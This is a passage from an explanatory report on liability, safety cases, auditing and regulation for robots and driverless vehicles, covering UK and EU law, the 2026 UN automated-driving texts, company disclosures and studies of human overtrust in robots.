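The human standard can also be too low. If an attentive driver would have missed the pedestrian in the dark coat, the computer driver wasn't negligent, even if a cheap lidar would have detected her. She would then need a product liability claim. It is also less clear which human a court should compare a robot with when the robot lifts patients or catches falling boxes.

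Burton and colleagues would make the user of a robot pay for the harm it causes, instead of the maker. Under their principle of "tech neutrality", the law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that is as risky for other people as the old one. For example, a shop might pay the full £10,000 cost of the injuries its porters cause each year. If robots caused £15,000 worth of injuries but victims could recover only £3,000 from the shop, it would save £7,000 by switching to robots, even though they are more dangerous. To remove this incentive, Burton and colleagues would treat the robot as if it were an employee, but only to make the shop vicariously liable for it. Stronger claims against manufacturers wouldn't be enough, because the shop would still avoid a cost that it pays when it uses porters.

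A robotaxi company that builds and runs its own cars would be the defendant under both proposals. In the garden centre, tech neutrality suits the customer better because she knows which shop she was in. The shop can then recover the money from the robot maker if its contract allows. But a small shop may not be able to pay for a serious injury, so tech neutrality works best with compulsory insurance.

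Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one named organisation responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. Before the government authorises such a vehicle, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and show it has the money and competence to keep the vehicle safe. The regulator can fine that company, and giving the regulator false safety information about the vehicle can be a crime. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

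The named company doesn't have to pay the victim directly. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't need to find the defect, and the insurer, which can afford experts, settles that with the maker later. This is probably the best arrangement for small claims. Burton and colleagues object that it covers only road vehicles, so it wouldn't help the customer in the garden centre.

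### The safety case as evidence

A maker's safety case could be its best defence in court. According to Legal 500, records of design trade-offs, standards and hazard analyses are critical to defending a design claim, if engineers wrote them at the time. Suppose the robot's makers had tested a sensor near the floor and rejected it because fallen leaves kept stopping the robot in front of people. A record of that decision from before the accident would be more convincing than the same explanation from a witness at the trial. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts also examine a system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care its makers took.

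The same document could lose the maker the case if it estimates that the robot misses one kneeling person in 500 and the maker sold the robot to shops anyway. The customer would then have proof of a known danger that she could never have afforded to produce herself. In the United States, it might also support punitive damages. But accepting a known risk isn't always negligent. Burton and colleagues explain that an English court may excuse it if the product is as safe as the maker could reasonably afford to make it and the remaining danger is proportionate to the benefits. The maker's reasons for accepting the risk therefore matter as much as the estimate.

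A maker can also claim too much in a safety case. It might write that its robot is safe because customers never enter the aisles where it works, and rely on a line in the manual to keep them out. Tesla told drivers in its instructions where not to use Autopilot, and the jury still held the company partly responsible. The maker would be in a stronger position with evidence that the robot stops when someone enters the aisle.

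Some companies may respond by writing down as little as possible. The EU's rules have made it riskier to withhold relevant evidence, because a court will presume a defect if the maker does so. But a court can't order a company to disclose an analysis that nobody wrote. If a maker never tested the robot with kneeling people, it has no damaging estimate in its files, and the customer's lawyer has to persuade the court that a careful company would have one.

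## Who should check the safety case, and what would justify trust?

If a maker never tested its robot near kneeling people, a careful reader of the safety case can notice the missing test before release. People disagree about who that reader should be. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal rules, while in the EU a public authority has to test and approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. A maker can also hire an outside company to audit its work.

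### The maker, a hired auditor or the state

Self-certification is quick and leaves the decision with the engineers who know the machine best. It works well if the standard sets a test that anyone can repeat, such as a stopping distance, because the government can buy a car later and run the test itself. A safety case has no such test. Regulators who depend on the company's account may also learn little, as Cruise's silence about the dragging in San Francisco showed.

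An approval authority can reject a system, which gives the maker a strong reason to answer its questions. But the authority needs engineers who can find mistakes in a safety argument about a neural network, and it has to compete for them with the companies it checks. It may also be too cautious, since the public will blame it for a crash after approval but not for the deaths that a delayed car would have prevented.

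A hired auditor may have the engineers to check a safety case, but it depends on its client for the next contract. The best evidence on this problem comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of the measurements repeated. Those auditors passed far fewer plants that should have failed, and the plants then polluted less. The remedy of having the maker pay for the audit without choosing the auditor would still work for physical AI systems, although a hazard list is harder to check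 than chimney emissions.

Even an honest auditor has to choose which evidence to check. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 pieces of evidence in a safety case don't support their claims. An auditor who checks 50 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one bad item, and checking 150 raises this to 96%. If only one item is bad, the chance with 50 checks is 2.5%. Random checks can therefore detect general sloppiness, but they are unlikely to find the one mistake that could kill someone. To find it, the auditor has to understand the machine well enough to start with the dangerous parts.

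### Two UN texts with different legal effects

The UN vehicle forum adopted two texts on 24 June 2026. They contain the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties, so countries with opposite views on approval can use them.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who checks a vehicle | A national approval authority | The maker or an authority, depending on the country |
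| Approval abroad | Other countries that apply the regulation recognise it | No mutual recognition |
| Effect on national law | Applies in member countries that don't opt out | Each country decides how much to adopt |

A country that can't adopt the GTR must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China is writing a more detailed national rule based on the GTR.

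Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027. Even then, individual states still have to issue approvals before driverless cars can go on the road, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out.

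Mutual recognition spares makers from repeating the same assessment in dozens of countries, but an authority's mistake can also carry over to every country that accepts its approval. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to those that only accept another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting the approval (GlobalAutoRegs). A maker could therefore look for the least demanding authority. Countries keep some protection through their own operating rules, such as the licensing regime in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

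### What the maker has to show

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on the safety case, the company's management system and in-service reports than on tests with a fixed pass mark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) wrote the most detailed public commentary on the requirements, going through the draft GTR section by section in a February letter to NHTSA. The Alliance is an interested party because it is the American car industry's trade association.

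The safety case must describe the system, set out the safety concept, and connect claims to evidence through explicit arguments. It must also define the operational design domain and address reasonably foreseeable situations within it. An independent reviewer must check the case. The Alliance notes that the draft did not specify whether this reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need, or who is responsible if they approve a case that turns out to be wrong.

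Some of the driving requirements would have ruled out designs that hurt people. When a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe, which Uber's software in Tempe was not built to do. After a collision, the car must stay still unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, tells it to move. Cruise's taxi would have broken that rule when it pulled over with a woman underneath. The Alliance objects that in much of America an officer may take a long time to arrive, which is a real problem on an unlit rural road.

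The management system consists of the company's procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them, and tracking suppliers and updates. Internal and independent auditors must examine it periodically. Uber's testing unit had no formal safety plan, and an audit would almost certainly have found this. An audit gives less protection when a company with excellent procedures has overlooked a hazard. The Alliance also complains that the draft left open how often audits would happen and whether one country would accept another's.

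The maker has to test in simulation, on a track and on public roads. A simulator can run thousands of variations of a pedestrian stepping off a kerb, track tests show how real brakes and sensors respond to a dummy, and road driving reveals situations that nobody thought to simulate. The maker must also show that its simulations are credible, including the qualifications of the staff who run them. The Alliance considers this far too prescriptive.

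Draft guidance from the spring, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, adds some useful detail:

- If the car is involved in a collision during road tests, the maker has to find the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the maker must show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.
- Tests with users should not rely only on engineers.
- An assessor can choose extra tests at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it, for instance to see how the car reacts to fog it was never meant to drive in.
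- Test organisations don't need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for laboratories.

These extra tests let the authority check the maker's results itself, but the draft GTR made them optional for each country. An authority could therefore accept a driverless car based only on documents and the maker's own tests.

After release, the maker must monitor its cars, investigate safety-related events and report them. Each car must carry a recorder whose data investigators can retrieve in a standard format. In the draft, an injury that needed medical attention or a car that needed towing could trigger a report. The Alliance argues that this would cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, or a car towed because of a broken sensor. Too many trivial reports can make the serious ones harder to find. But a threshold based only on injury and damage would have missed Waymo's school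 bus violations.

The European Commission is studying ways to measure danger before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a test on recordings of ordinary driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by the distance to the vehicle in front, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Judged by the estimated time to a collision, the figure was 83.2%. Because crashes are so rare, most alarms based on either measure would still be false. The measures are more useful for comparing one software version with the next.

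### Gaps that the drafters have found

Governments began listing problems with the texts within months of adopting them. In a September 2026 paper, Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, so a maker might have to satisfy a rule that no authority is told to check. Britain also identified assessments with no matching requirement.

The drafters left some topics for later, including remote assistance, which played a part in Waymo's school bus violation in January. Britain has since proposed common definitions, and possibly new requirements for what a car does when expected help doesn't arrive. The European Commission wants makers to have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a plan would address shutdowns like Apollo Go's in Wuhan.

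Japan has raised a hard technical question about some newer driving systems, which use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. An authority can't easily see why such a model acted as it did, reproduce the behaviour or find the root cause of a crash. Yet the draft guidance requires a root cause for collisions during testing. Japan proposes to identify the issues first and then consider whether these systems need their own requirements.

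The Netherlands proposes another layer of management for AI, covering how a company handles training data, model development and changes. The proposal would avoid both special product tests and a new approval for each model update. This would save a great deal of work, but it would also mean trusting the company's process just after retraining, when evidence is weakest.

Government representatives from Canada, France and Japan co-chair a workshop, set up in October, on how countries apply the rules. Its two secretaries come from the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, and OICA, the international carmakers' association. They bring expertise that few ministries have, but they represent the companies that sell and buy audits.

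The rules also leave out driver-assistance systems, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes, so a car like the Tesla in the Florida crash would not need this kind of safety case.

### The American objection to approval in advance

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the GTR but opposes using it to make American companies wait for approval. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a car complies. There is no agreed way to measure the requirement to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and NHTSA has acknowledged that the data and methods for such performance standards don't yet exist. The Alliance would let companies release their vehicles and have NHTSA review documents, audit processes and focus on problems that appear in service.

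It also argues that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages. If so, a European approval is worth less than it appears. But the same shortage would weaken the later audits that the Alliance prefers, and by then the public would already be sharing the road with the cars. The argument is stronger against long delays than against review in advance, and a deadline for the authority's decision would answer much of it.

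The Alliance also worries about lawsuits, and wants legal protection so that lawyers can't use a company's internal safety analyses as admissions in court. Engineers might well write more candidly with such protection. But a victim with a broken wrist may have no other affordable proof that the maker knew about the danger. A narrower rule could protect an engineer's early doubts while keeping the final risk estimate, and the decision to accept it, available as evidence.

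Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the UN text into American regulations. Representative Bob Latta's SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over driverless vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. Small trucking businesses object to another bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, because nobody independent would verify driverless truck makers' claims. These businesses aren't neutral, since they would compete with driverless trucks, but the lack of independent verification is the main weakness of self-certification.

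For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. The agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

### Robots under European law

In the EU, robots fall under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and lets makers assess most machines themselves. But an independent body must assess any safety component or built-in safety system that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The maker pays this body, though a national authority supervises it.

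Whether outside review is needed therefore depends on what the learned software does. The maker can certify a parcel-sorting arm without outside review if a light curtain protects people from it, however complicated the sorting network is. If a learned camera system decides when the arm must slow down for a person, an outsider may have to check that system. This closely matches the containment view. But a kitchen robot whose only safety function is a conventional force limit might not need this review, however poor its model's judgement. The wording is also awkward to apply to a network whose weights the maker has frozen, since it learned its behaviour but no longer changes.

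The AI Act adds duties for AI used as a safety component in a product that requires outside assessment. These duties were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. The EU has since amended the timetable, and published summaries give different dates. Robot makers can't wait for the dates to be settled, because the Machinery Regulation applies first.

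Home robots have even less specific guidance. The international standard ISO 13482 covers personal care robots such as mobile servants, but it dates from 2014, before robot foundation models. The draft standard for robots that balance themselves doesn't cover homes. No rule comparable to the UN regulations requires the maker of a household humanoid to submit a safety case for the whole machine, although the maker may have to justify individual safety functions.

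### What companies publish and what they keep

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2025) sets out the dozen criteria Waymo uses to decide whether new software is ready, including the predicted risk of collisions, compliance with traffic rules and how often the cars impede other traffic. Outsiders can judge whether these criteria are sensible, but the paper doesn't give the results for any particular release, so they can't tell how easily the version that entered closed freeway lanes passed.

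In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its remote assistance programme. The assistant's mistake about the Austin school bus came two months later. Auditors examine training and procedures and can't guarantee each reply, so one wrong answer doesn't show that the audit was poor. But readers can infer little from the mere existence of an audit. For them to infer more, the audit report would have to include how often assistants make mistakes and what the car does when they do.

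Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. In its published safety case framework, it argues that its trucks are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, and splits each of these claims into smaller ones. Soon after the launch, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but maintained that its system didn't need one. Unlike a motorist driving next to the truck, Paccar could examine more than the published outline and had the power to insist on a change.

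The public can generally see the structure of these arguments but not the underlying evidence: the failed tests, the hazards that engineers accepted, and the results for small groups of people. The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA provide some of this evidence. In 2026 the agency asked to renew those reporting requirements for three years in a reduced form, which it describes in its filing as a sharper focus on safety-critical information. Whether outsiders lose anything important depends on which details the shorter reports omit.

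A company can open its safety case to outside checks without publishing all of it. SMIRK's developers could release everything because they had nothing to sell, whereas a robotaxi company has trade secrets and reasonable fears about security. It could still let independent researchers query the test results without copying them, or publish the miss rate for each type of pedestrian without revealing how the detector works.

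### People who follow a faulty robot

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a machine. A machine is trustworthy if that reliance is justified. People can trust a machine that is not trustworthy, or distrust one that is.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, performing badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, set off the alarm and had the robot point people towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had seen it fail. Even with only 13 people, this result is hard to reconcile with fewer than 79% of people following a robot they had seen fail. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come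 in.

Volunteers in a university building may have assumed that the researchers would not let them get hurt, so they might have been more sceptical of the robot in a real fire. But a robot labelled as an emergency guide would seem just as authoritative then.

A newer study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), examined high-stakes decisions without the physical danger. People in a simulation decided whether a drone should fire on targets they had seen only briefly, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another, although the researchers had told them its advice could be wrong. A human in the loop offers little protection if random disagreement can reverse that person's decision more than half the time.

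People trust vehicle automation both too much and too little. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers who confuse hands-free assistance with self-driving may pay too little attention, or may distrust the technology and switch it off, losing its benefits. Distrust of driverless cars is widespread. In a survey published in February 2025 by AAA, the American motoring organisation, 13% of drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten said they were afraid to.

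Such figures measure reputation, because few of the people surveyed are likely to have ridden in a driverless car and none could have inspected a safety case. If trust rose to 60% next year, the cars would be no safer. Waymo's injury record also suggests that low trust does not show the cars are dangerous.

Makers can design machines that depend less on people judging them correctly. For cars that may hand control back, the UN rules already require the system to check that the user is available. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed stricter rules in autumn 2026. The car would stop any film it was showing as soon as the handover began, gradually reduce its own control, and bring itself to a safe condition if the user was not suitably engaged in time. Japan has proposed a lamp to show people outside the car that it is in automated mode, and reports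 that about 70% of respondents in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany want some way to tell.

### Evidence in proportion to the danger

Passengers can't check a safety case themselves, so a reasonable passenger relies on someone who has. How independent that person needs to be and how much evidence they should ask for depend on the harm the machine can do when it goes wrong. The table gives one way to match independence and evidence to that harm, based on the strengths and weaknesses of each kind of evidence.

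| Machine | Who should check | Evidence that would justify trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm behind a light curtain | The maker, under existing standards | Measured stopping times and the failure rate of the guard |
| Mobile robot among shoppers or workers | An auditor the maker did not choose | Detection results for each group, such as people kneeling or in wheelchairs, and counts of near misses |
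| General-purpose robot in a home | An independent laboratory, with a regulator able to stop sales | Force limits, plus tests on hazards its developers have never seen, repeated after each change to the model |
| Fleet of driverless taxis or trucks | A public authority with access to the raw data | A full safety case, an independent braking monitor, the crash record per mile, and a rehearsed plan for a fleet-wide failure |

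The home robot is the least settled of these cases. It may move slowly, but it works around children, medicines and hot stoves with no trained worker nearby. Its maker could start with a short list of tasks and add others as evidence accumulates, much as robotaxi companies began with a few well-mapped districts.

None of this evidence justifies trust indefinitely, so the authority should state in advance when it would withdraw approval. Suppose a robotaxi company predicts that its cars will illegally pass at most one in every 10,000 stopped school buses they encounter. If the prediction is right and the encounters are independent, the chance of two or more violations in the first 1,000 encounters is about 0.5%. If the authority saw two, it could bar the cars from school routes that same day.
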